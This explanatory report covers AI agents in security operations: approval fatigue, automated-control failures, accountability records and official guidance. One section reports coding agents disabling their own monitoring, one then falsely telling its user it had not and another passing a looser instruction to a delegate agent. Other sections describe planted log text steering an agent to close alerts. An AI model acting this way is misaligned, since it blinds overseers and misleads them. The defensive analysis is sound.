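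*Stop Pressing 1*, a poster by Sabri at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, proposes a stricter test. Before approving an action, the operator types a prediction of what the agent will do, and the software compares it with what the agent does. Some of the agent's actions contain planted misbehaviour, such as a changed setting or an undisclosed side effect. Sabri would count how often operators catch it and how often they wrongly flag clean requests. The plan also covers whether a compromised agent could write misleading questions for its approver. The published abstract gives no results, and the pilot uses high-school computer science classes, so its findings may not apply well to trained analysts.

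### Replacing approvals with policies and monitoring

Some security leaders think people should write policies for AI agents and monitor them instead of approving individual actions. One reason is that companies will soon run thousands of agents, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that approval fails because people stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, says in Expert Insights' *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* that her company already relies least on the security controls that depend on human behaviour.

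Repeated approval is a weak control, but monitoring also depends on attention. Watching an agent that is nearly always right is the job that Bainbridge thought people do badly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent varies with their trust in it, the time they have and how tired they are.

A monitor may also intervene too late. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds and a monitor needs two minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will take 12 more actions in that time. Of ISACA's respondents, 32% thought they would need up to an hour, in which the agent could take 360 actions. Staff can release 12 isolated laptops fairly easily, but monitoring alone is a poor safeguard for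 actions they can't fully undo.

Policies avoid this delay because software applies them before the agent acts. Yan tested a simple version of such policies with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model decided which actions needed approval. The third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

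The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group asked to approve each action blocked 60%. But people in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

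The experiment is therefore better evidence of people's reluctance to set firm rules than of how well firm rules work. It also gives reason to doubt that fewer requests make people more careful. People who set rules saw an average of 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to review every action. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the dangerous actions. Security staff would presumably set rules more carefully than volunteers in an 11-minute session, but nobody seems to have run this comparison in a SOC.

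Software-enforced rules can work well when the relevant facts are on record. Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that would break the user's instructions. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%. A similar program could enforce a rule against isolating both payroll clerks' laptops on the same day, but someone would first have to think of the rule.

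IANS recommends using AI for frequent, reversible security tasks and requiring a person's approval for anything that could disrupt operations or cause irreversible damage. This fits the evidence better than having people approve every action or only monitor, because it saves their attention for the few decisions where a late correction would not help. The rules for automated actions need at least as much attention, because a mistaken rule affects every action it covers rather than just one. Staff should therefore run each new rule against past alerts before it takes effect.

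## What a wrong or manipulated action can do

Security software can badly damage the network it protects, because it runs on most of the machines there and has permission to stop programs, delete files and disable accounts. The software that failed in the largest documented case was the kind that carries out containment. That case therefore gives the best idea of how far a mistake can spread, even though it involved no autonomous verdict or containment action.

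### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file of new rules for recognising attacks, and millions of them crashed. Part of CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch every program and block malicious ones. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole computer. To start before most malicious programs can run, the software also loads early in start-up, so a computer could crash again whenever it restarted.

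CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch. The new rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about how programs communicate, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never read it, and the fault got through CrowdStrike's tests and several releases. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value in that position. When the software looked for the missing value, it read memory it should not have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the rules because it, too, was designed for 21 values.

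The outage is evidence of how fast and how widely a faulty update can spread, but not of how well AI judges attacks, because CrowdStrike's engineers write these rules and the company describes them as separate from its AI models. Bizz Buzz's *CrowdStrike* (2024) quotes the company's statement that computers online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC might be affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices. If they all received the file in those 78 minutes, the average was about 109,000 a minute. The affected devices were under 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers include many organisations that run critical services.

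Requiring approval for every containment action would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, because the file was an update and they had little control over when such updates arrived. CrowdStrike has since let them choose where and when to install these updates.

The best measurements of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage come from hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks, which scanned hospitals' internet-facing services every few hours. They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that failed, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including access to health records, medical scans and fetal monitoring. Among hospitals whose network addresses stopped responding, about 58% recovered within six hours and about 8%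 took more than 48 hours.

Some of these failures would have happened anyway, but probably not many. One of the researchers' two types of scan recorded an average of six failures a day in the two weeks before the outage and 128 on the day itself. The scans could not show whether staff had another way to reach a patient's records, and the study did not measure harm to patients. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported on the day of the outage that some hospitals noticed little or no effect, while others delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures.

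Recovery was slow because, according to Tully and colleagues, someone had to repair each computer by hand. If a hospital had 5,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians, and each repair took 15 minutes, the technicians would need more than 62 hours of nonstop work. Worldwide, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

A mistaken isolation should usually be much easier to reverse, even if it affects as many machines, because an operator can release an isolated laptop remotely.

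### Automatic controls that hit the wrong target

Smaller incidents are closer to what a security agent might do, because in them a control worked as designed but acted on something harmless.

In 2026 attackers broke into a support portal at DigiCert, which issues the digital certificates computers use to decide which websites and programs to trust. According to the technology news site Notebookcheck, they obtained codes for a limited number of certificates used to sign software. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, and Microsoft added a detection to Defender to protect customers from programs signed with them.

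Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that after an update on 30 April, an overly broad detection in Defender flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates, on which trust in its other certificates depends. Defender removed the root certificates from some Windows systems. Microsoft corrected the detection within days, but some organisations had already taken the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt entire systems.

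People decided on those rebuilds, which probably did more damage than the missing certificates. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a post on a software developer's blog, advises extreme care before concluding that a detection is wrong, because attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. The advice is sensible, but a team following it in this case would have been slower to recognise Microsoft's mistake. A false verdict can therefore do harm even when the product leaves every action to a person.

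On 20 April 2025, Microsoft's login service, Entra, locked people out of their accounts after falsely reporting that their credentials had leaked. According to Microsoft's explanation, relayed by the security company SOCRadar, Microsoft had mistakenly recorded some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have recorded only details about the tokens. When Microsoft invalidated those tokens, it set off the false alerts, and a small percentage of users lost access between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC.

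Microsoft's explanation may be incomplete. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes a lockout on Saturday 19 April, the day before the period Microsoft gave. The administrator suspected that Microsoft had just switched on a new function to detect leaked credentials. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave users differing explanations.

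If Microsoft's explanation is right, one security measure produced the evidence that made another go wrong. A SOC with several agents could have the same problem. One agent might reset 50 passwords as a precaution, and a second, detecting that 50 people are failing to log in, might disable their accounts.

Human decisions can cause similar damage. Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, reports that an employee responding to a report of a phishing site stored on its file service, R2, accidentally disabled all of R2 instead of just that site. R2 was unavailable to every customer for 59 minutes. The company's tools did not block the command because they did not recognise R2 as one of its own services. Cloudflare then changed the software to block such commands and planned to require a second person's approval for unusual ones.

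No public report appears to describe a language-model agent in a security product choosing a containment action that seriously harmed its own customer. This is only mildly reassuring, because there have been few opportunities for such a mistake. Most teams in the survey Vectra AI reports did not let their AI carry out actions. A company whose agent isolated the wrong server for an hour would also have little reason to announce it. The wrong containment actions in Barnes's simulated incidents suggest such a mistake is quite possible.

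The security company e2e-assure warns that an agent with the power to isolate machines can do "real damage off bad evidence", whether the agent invented the evidence, misread it or received it from an attacker. It adds that one wrong action against an important live system could set back a customer's use of AI by years. That seems plausible, since the staff who run the system would have good reason to oppose giving the agent more authority.

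### What staff can undo

Staff can usually reverse a containment action, but not everything that happened while it was in force.

| Action | How staff reverse it | What they may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Release it from the security console | A missed meeting or deadline |
| Disable a payroll clerk's account | Enable it again | The bank's cut-off time for that day's payments |
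| Block a supplier's address | Lift the block | An order the supplier could not confirm in time |
| Isolate a hospital's imaging server | Release it | Procedures that doctors cancelled or delayed |
| Wipe and rebuild a computer | Restore its files from a backup | Recent work and evidence of what the intruder did |

Suppose an agent isolates the payroll computer at 16:30 on a Friday, and the bank stops accepting payments at 17:00. If staff release the computer at 16:55, the company may lose nothing, but if they release it at 17:10, salaries may not arrive until after the weekend. Assuming a fixed amount of harm per minute would therefore be badly wrong. A score that rates isolation as highly reversible also fails to account for this difference, because the harm depends on what the computer was about to do.

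Running the command that reverses an action may take up very little of the recovery time, as an hour in Cloudflare's timeline shows.

| Stage | Time (UTC) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Employee disables R2; critical alerts start | 08:12–08:17 | 5 |
| Engineers look for the cause | 08:17–08:42 | 25 |
| Engineers try to reverse the action, then find a team that can | 08:42–08:57 | 15 |
| That team restores the service | 08:57–09:13 | 16 |

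Diagnosis was the longest stage. The engineers responsible for R2 did not know that a colleague handling abuse reports had disabled it until they reviewed the service's recent changes. An agent in a SOC could easily cause the same delay. If it isolates a database server at 03:00 and records this only in the security console, the database team may spend half an hour looking for a hardware fault. Messaging that team at the moment of isolation would take almost no effort.

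The engineers then found that they couldn't use their normal tool to turn R2 back on, because the tool depended on R2. Containment can cause the same problem. If an agent disables the accounts of everyone who can enable accounts, or isolates the server they log in through, nobody can undo its work in the usual way. Customers can prepare by keeping an emergency administrator account that the agent has no right to disable. That account would be especially valuable to an intruder, so the SOC should treat any use of it as an alert.

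Cloudflare lost none of the files that customers stored on R2, but it permanently lost up to 13.6% of the log data that certain jobs were sending to R2 and up to 4.5% of the data in other log deliveries. For a SOC, such a gap could hide part of a real intrusion. An agent that isolates a log server by mistake could therefore destroy some of the evidence needed to judge its other actions, although many sensors can store records for a while and send them later.

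### When many customers run the same software

A mistake at one company is easier to manage than the same mistake at a thousand companies on the same day. Suppose each of 1,000 customers has a 1% chance per year of a fault that makes its security product isolate most of its computers. If the faults are independent, about ten customers suffer one in a typical year. If all 1,000 run the same software and always fail together, the long-run average is still ten a year, but the faults all occur in about one year in 100, when every customer has most of its computers isolated at the same time.

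A wrong action by a security product probably does much more total harm if it affects all the product's users at once than if it affects a few at a time, because organisations rely on each other to recover. Ten affected companies can hire outside technicians, and ten affected hospitals can send patients to nearby hospitals. If every hospital in a city runs the same product, diverting patients may not help, because the other hospitals may be affected too.

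A simultaneous failure of language-model agents might be less widespread than CrowdStrike's, because the faulty file crashed computers regardless of how their owners used them, whereas an agent's verdict depends on local evidence. For 1,000 agents to make the same mistake, they would also need to encounter the same misleading evidence. This could happen if, for example, an update to popular accounting software made it scan networks in a way that resembled an intruder. Products from different vendors may also use the same underlying model, so buying from two vendors does not guarantee independent judgements.

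Shared software also makes corrections faster. Microsoft had to fix its DigiCert detection only once, and customers did not each have to diagnose the fault. If every organisation wrote its own detections, there would be fewer mass failures, but most of the detections would be worse and many would go uncorrected for years.

Vendors can keep most of the benefit by releasing changes in stages. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, checking for crashes or a jump in false positives before each step. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers on 19 July, and staff had stopped the release there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, customers in the last group wait longer for protection. In an emergency like the DigiCert theft, a vendor will be tempted to skip the wait, even though a hurried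 detection is more likely to be wrong.

Staged release works best for failures that people notice quickly, such as crashes. But suppose a new version of a model wrongly closes the alerts for an extra 2% of real attacks. A SOC with five real attacks a day would miss one more every ten days, and nothing on screen would show it. To catch such a fault, the vendor or customer would need to replay known attacks through each new version before giving it live alerts.

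The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would deliberately apply some defensive actions across many organisations. Blocking a malicious web domain nationwide would protect thousands of organisations within minutes, but wrongly blocking the domain of a company that handles card payments would stop sales at every business that relied on it. A national block therefore needs stronger evidence than a local one, even though the command is the same.

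### Provoking or misleading the agent

An intruder can also cause a wrong action deliberately. The simplest way is to make something harmless look dangerous so that the defender shuts it down. Older security measures already have this weakness. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so a stranger who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out. An intruder can exploit an agent that isolates computers in a similar way, with much larger effects.

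Manipulating an agent into a harmful action matters most when the agent has rights that the intruder lacks. An intruder who already controls the order server can switch it off directly. One who controls only a receptionist's laptop can't, but might be able to create enough suspicious activity around the server that the agent isolates it. An agent that responds quickly and predictably to real attacks is also easier to manipulate.

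Manipulation also makes the *D*/(*D* + *L*) threshold for acting on a suspected attack less reliable. Suppose isolating the payroll computer by mistake (*D*) costs $2,000 on 29 days of the month and $100,000 on payday, while a correct isolation always prevents a loss (*L*) of $200,000. The average mistake then costs about $5,300, which gives a threshold of 2.6%. The threshold on payday should be 33%. Ordinary mistakes fall on random days, so a threshold based on the average cost would work reasonably well over a year. But an intruder who wanted to stop the salaries would always provoke the isolation on payday. For any action that an outsider could provoke, *D* should therefore be the cost on the worst day, or the agent should have less authority on that day.

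A second method works only on software that uses a language model. Intruders choose some of the text that ends up in a security log, such as file names and the contents of emails. Software with fixed rules handles this text as data, but a language model reads it together with its own instructions and may treat part of it as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. Planted text could lead an agent to close an alert about the intruder or to act against an uncompromised machine.

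It is hard to say how often planted text would cause current products to take a wrong action. Every incident in Barnes's test contained planted text, so the results do not show how many of the wrong actions the text caused. Running the same incidents with and without the text would show this, and a customer could do that with its own agent.

Manipulating an agent into closing an alert is probably more dangerous than manipulating it into isolating a server. People complain within minutes if a server is wrongly isolated, and someone investigates, but a wrongly closed alert has no visible effect, so the intruder can carry on.

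No known method stops prompt injection completely. e2e-assure summarises the NCSC's advice as managing the remaining risk through design instead of waiting for a perfect fix. For example, a SOC could prevent the agent from closing an alert about an important account without at least one piece of evidence that the intruder could not have written. For the 02:00 login, a phone call to the employee would qualify, and a door record showing that the employee was in the building might, but the name of the program running on the laptop would not.

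### When the right to write rules includes the right to act

An attacker may not need to mislead an agent if a lesser permission already lets them control what the security product does. Elastic, which makes a widely used log store and security product, disclosed a flaw of this kind in August 2026, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-72665. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72665* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cyber security institute's database, dates the flaw's publication to 13 August.

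Elastic's customers can write detection rules and attach a response to a rule, so that the product acts on the affected computer when the rule matches. The product separates the right to write rules from the right to use responses. This is useful because a junior analyst might need to write rules without having the authority to isolate a server.

According to Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-96)* (2026), a flaw in Kibana let users who could write and run detection rules trigger response actions they did not have permission to use. Depending on the action, this could reveal information from a computer or change its state. Elastic rated the severity 8.1 out of 10 and offered no workaround, so customers who ran the software themselves had to install a new version. The flaw affected every release from 8.5.0 to 8.19.19 and from 9.0.0 to 9.4.4.

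Elastic fixed a closely related flaw in the same update. *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-95)* (2026) explains that someone who only had permission to write rules could attach actions to them, such as isolating a computer, which the product would carry out whenever the rule raised an alert. A badly or maliciously written rule that matched ordinary activity could therefore have taken many computers offline.

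Elastic gave this second flaw a severity score of 6.5, which assumes no effect on availability, meaning whether people can use a system. That is odd for a flaw that lets someone cut computers off from the network. With a high rating for availability and everything else unchanged, the standard formula would give 8.1. A customer who immediately installs fixes for only the most severe flaws might have put this one off because of the lower score.

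Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.12, 9.2.6, 9.3.1 Security Update (ESA-2026-19)* (2026) covers an earlier missing check on response actions, which the company disclosed in March. Elastic advised customers who could not yet update to let people manage detection rules only if they also had the right to use response actions, and to check existing rules for unauthorised actions.

None of these flaws involves AI, and Elastic does not report that anyone exploited them. They matter here because customers increasingly use permissions to limit what an AI agent can do. A customer might let an agent write detection rules, which seems harmless, but allow only people to isolate computers. In an affected version, the agent could have isolated computers anyway. An intruder who took over the agent, or misled it with planted text, might have been able to do the same.

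The same reasoning applies to permissions that no vendor would class as a flaw. Any person or program that can edit an agent's instructions, its list of exempt machines or the intelligence it consults about dangerous addresses can influence what it does. A SOC that wants to know who can isolate its servers has to include these as well as anyone with permission to isolate servers directly. The most direct test is to log in to a test network with each less privileged role and try to cause an isolation.

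### Agents with administrative rights

Agents may also weaken security controls when nobody has attacked or misled them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work inside the company disabled part of the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving AI. The cases illustrate the risk of giving an agent enough rights to change the systems that monitor it. Because these were coding agents, the cases do not show how often agents in security products would disable monitoring.

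In the first case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), a person had told the agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. The agent later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed its monitoring to match an example it was copying. It then falsely told the user that it had not.

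Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring. In *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, Zorz (2026) reports that the first initially concluded that the instruction did not cover safety alerts, then changed course. The second had explicit instructions never to disable the monitor, but passed on a looser version when it delegated the work to another agent. Neither case received the severity rating that would have paged OpenAI's security team at once, and no automatic control stopped either agent.

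OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for why an agent launched a program with monitoring turned off. One possibility it raises is "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent goes too far in trying to finish its task. It also plans to test whether its models tend to evade this kind of monitoring in particular. The company has seen several other such cases, but outsiders can't calculate how often they occur without the total number of tasks.

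A security agent could face similar instructions every day. An analyst might tell it to reduce duplicate alerts, or to stop messaging the night team about a noisy server. If the agent read either request too broadly, it could silence a real warning. The Five Eyes agencies advise that a person review any request to delete logs, but that would not prevent this, because an agent can silence a warning without deleting any logs. In OpenAI's first case, Zorz reports, the monitor kept recording its findings but stopped sending them to anyone.

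OpenAI has changed the automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions so that it looks specifically for attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to shut down any program that lacks adequate monitoring. A SOC can take a simpler precaution by using a system the agent has no permission to change to send a harmless test alert every hour through the same channels as real alerts. If the test alert does not arrive, the person on duty should find out why before relying on the agent's explanation.

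## Establishing who decided

Suppose the agent was wrong about the 02:00 login. The finance employee had asked a help-desk technician to copy the quarter-end files overnight. The technician connected through the remote-support program, tried two other servers while looking for the right folder, and forgot to open a ticket. The agent isolated the laptop at 02:04, the copying stopped halfway, and the company filed its accounts late. The finance director wants to know who decided to isolate the laptop.

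Nobody ordered the isolation that night, but several people and organisations had shaped it.

| Who | What they did | How it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Trained the agent and updated its model in September | The new version treats remote-support programs at night as a strong sign of an intruder |
| Customer's administrator | Let the agent isolate any ordinary laptop without approval | Nobody had to confirm the isolation |
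| Managed service that runs the tool overnight | Gave one analyst forty customers to watch | The analyst had little time for each notice |
| Analyst on duty | Opened the notice at 02:10 and did nothing | The laptop stayed offline until 07:30 |
| Customer's head of security | Accepted the risk of mistaken isolations after a trial in March | The agent had this authority at all |

The technician's missing ticket mattered too, because the agent had searched for one. If any of these six had acted differently, the laptop would probably have stayed online or come back within minutes, so each can truthfully point to the other five. The vendor may also rent its model from a company with which the customer has no contract.

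It is more useful to ask what each of them could have changed with what they knew at the time. The vendor's update deserves the most attention if the model from before September would have left the laptop alone, and the administrator's policy does if that model would have isolated it too. The Five Eyes agencies' guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, lists this difficulty of tracing an action among the main risks of agents.

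The analyst's part is especially hard to reconstruct. The log records a click when an analyst approves an action, but it may not distinguish an analyst who read the notice and judged the isolation sensible from one who opened the notice by accident.

### What a usable record contains

Two industry coalitions told NIST, the US standards agency, that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that the coalitions want records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Such a record for the finance laptop might look like this.

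| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Triage agent 7, run by the managed service for this customer | Which software acted, and for whom |
| Permission | "Isolate ordinary laptops", granted by the administrator on 3 March | Who gave it the authority |
| Evidence | Every query and its results, including the empty ticket search | Whether the agent overlooked something or the information did not exist |
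| Versions | Model of 14 September, policy 12 | Whether anything changed after the trial |
| Action | Isolation command sent at 02:04:10, confirmed at 02:04:13 | What happened, and when |
| Human approval | None, because the policy did not require it; notice opened at 02:10 | Whether a person had a chance to intervene |

Logs can show whether a person or an agent acted only if the agent has its own identity. If an agent isolates a laptop using an analyst's login, the log will show that the analyst did it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for logging in, warns that investigators then cannot tell whether the person or the agent was responsible. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. The post also warns against permanent keys, because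 anyone who obtains one can use it. A log entry under the agent's name would then be weak evidence that the agent acted.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent unique, short-lived identities, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. But an auditor may find an expired identity in the log months later, so the SOC has to keep a register that links each old identity to its agent and the agent's owner.

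Agents also pass work to each other. In one of the OpenAI cases, an agent had instructions never to disable a monitor but gave a looser version to the agent it delegated to. A record of only the original instruction would not have explained the second agent's behaviour. NIST mentions a standard in development, Transaction Tokens, that would carry the details of an authorisation along the whole chain of people and agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents at its recent San Francisco meeting. A finished standard is probably not close.

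The SOC should save the results of the agent's queries as well as the queries themselves. A laptop that was offline may send its records hours late, so the same query a week later can return evidence the agent never received. The saved results need not take up much storage. If an agent handles 500 alerts a day, runs 20 queries on each and receives 50 kilobytes per query, a year's results take up about 180 gigabytes.

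Someone may also want to change the record afterwards. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. One established method stores a short fingerprint with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If the SOC keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint out of an intruder's reach, it can detect a change to an older entry because the fingerprints will no longer match. The method cannot reveal that the agent never logged an action, so the EDR product that carried out the isolation should keep its own log of the command.

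A recorded approval shows who clicked, but not necessarily that they made a considered decision. NIST warns that clicking "allow" from habit undermines the accountability that approval is meant to provide. The record should therefore include what the approver saw and how long the request was open, because an approval after two seconds is weak evidence that they thought about the action.

### Why an explanation is weaker evidence than a log

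The agent's written explanation is much easier to read than a list of queries, and the finance director will probably receive only the explanation. But the explanation is less reliable than the list, because it may not describe what determined the verdict.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

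Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The questions were also easy enough to answer without much written reasoning, whereas an investigation of several steps may depend more on what the model writes down. The experiment still shows that a model can explain its answer fluently and leave out what changed that answer.

For the finance laptop, the explanation might cite the attempts to reach unfamiliar servers when the remote-support program was the deciding factor. Staff who believed the explanation might add those servers to the employee's normal activity, and the agent would still isolate the next laptop the help desk worked on at night.

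Replaying the decision would be more informative. If the agent isolates the laptop in 18 of 20 runs on the saved evidence, but in only 5 of 20 when the record of the remote-support program is removed, that record clearly influenced the decision. The SOC can run this test only if it has saved the evidence and can still use the same version of the model.

Sometimes one component decides and another writes the explanation. In SENTINEL-RL, for example, a separately trained policy chose the steps of the investigation, and the language model could only infer why it had chosen them.

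A log is also incomplete, because it shows what the agent looked up and did but not how it weighed what it found. The agent's explanation can still help an investigator decide which log entries to read first. If the two conflict, the log should carry more weight, as it should have when OpenAI's agent removed monitoring and then told a user it had not.

### When the vendor changes the model

The head of security accepted the risk in March, based on a trial. The vendor replaced the model in September, and the agent began to isolate laptops it would previously have left alone. The settings and written policy stayed the same, and nobody at the customer made a new decision, even though the March trial had not tested the new model.

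It is unclear how much notice security agent vendors give before changing a model. The better-documented precautions, such as Microsoft's audit mode for new detectors and CrowdStrike's staged release of new rules, cover other kinds of update. They reduce the chance of a bad update, but neither gives customers the results of a retest on their own alerts.

Developers who buy access to a model directly can often ask for a fixed, dated version. Customers of a finished security product usually depend on the vendor to ask for one. Results can change even when the model name stays the same, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped without explanation in tests by Kassianik and colleagues.

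Customers can do some retesting themselves by replaying past alerts with known outcomes through each new version. If an update changes the verdict on 2% of alerts, a replay of 200 alerts has a 98% chance of including at least one changed verdict, while a replay of 20 has a 33% chance. Some verdicts vary from run to run even without an update, so customers also need to know how often the old version changed its verdict on the same evidence.

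NIST (2026) includes several suitable controls in an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts events such as machine failures. They include formal change control, analysis of a change's likely impact, and a separate environment for testing it. None of these is specific to predictive models, and a customer could write them into a contract for a security agent. The contract could require the vendor to give two weeks' notice of a model change, put the model version in every record, and keep the old version available for a month so that the SOC can compare the two.

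A notice period can leave the customer exposed, because an update may fix a weakness that attackers are already exploiting. The customer could accept an urgent update at once but require approval for every isolation until the agent has passed the replay. The SOC would respond somewhat more slowly for a day or two, but the head of security would have made a decision about the new version.

### The NCSC's August 2026 guidance

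In August the NCSC published interim guidance on AI agents in general. CIR Magazine notes that it followed a government-backed assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances of agents taking autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls. The agency also advises giving each agent one identity and not relying on the safety features built into a model.

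For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends making named individuals or groups responsible for an agent's activity and having someone monitor it in real time, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should log what agents do as part of their security operations, and regularly reassess whether the autonomy they have granted still matches the risk they will tolerate. It would be sensible to reassess this when the model changes.

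Making a group responsible is practical because no individual can be on call every night, but it also makes it easier for members to assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. A security operations centre could name the group in its policy and use the rota to show which member was responsible at any given time.

Some of the advice needs adapting for security agents. DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants agents always to run in sandboxes, but an agent that isolates laptops has to act on machines outside its sandbox. The customer can approximate this by allowing only a few specified commands out of the sandbox. The guidance also suggests that stopping an agent may mean cutting its connection to the network or to the model. A SOC that does this during an attack has to respond without the agent, so it should decide beforehand who takes over the agent's open cases.

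The guidance is a temporary measure, and the NCSC is preparing a formal version with its partners.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is working on both agent identity and controls for agents. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists security agents, both those that act and those that only recommend, as a possible subject for a demonstration project. The researchers point out that these agents carry extra risk because security data is sensitive. The project would use commercial products and produce a practical guide.

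The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk. The summary still describes the project as planned. In the meantime, NIST has published shorter advice, including an October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The project would at first leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The agent on the finance laptop is an awkward case because an outside company runs it, but the customer has given it powerful rights. Many smaller organisations buy security this way, so a guide covering only a company's own agents would be of limited help to them.

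The controls are further behind. NIST plans a set of overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. Its January plan listed the volume on agents last of five and scheduled the whole series to be final in 2027, if resources allowed. First drafts were due by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. On 20 October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline, so the schedule seems to have slipped. The page's new title follows a September executive order requiring US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

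NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is closer to immediate use. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including collecting and keeping evidence, and protecting the systems that monitor agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also suit those that deploy them.

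The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits set for it. The mistaken isolation of the finance laptop would not meet this definition, because the agent had permission to isolate it. The agencies also treat an action caused by an attacker's planted text as instructed, so they would not count that as the agent's own failure of control either. A SOC needs to record both kinds of event, and it can tell them apart only if it has kept the text the agent read.

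### A named owner without control

Naming someone as responsible may only decide in advance whom to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The head of security in the example could easily be in this position. The vendor chose the model, the managed service decided how many analysts worked at night, and nobody mentioned the September update. The analyst with forty customers is even more exposed to blame, because the log shows that they opened the notice.

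People should be accountable for decisions they can make. Earlier NCSC guidance takes roughly this view. DIGIT reports that the guidance makes a person accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it receives, the safeguards around it and the consequences, and that it tells organisations to define these roles before they connect the agent to real systems. A head of security can refuse to deploy an agent or can narrow its access, during office hours and with time to think. It is much fairer to hold someone accountable for those choices than for a notice at 02:10.

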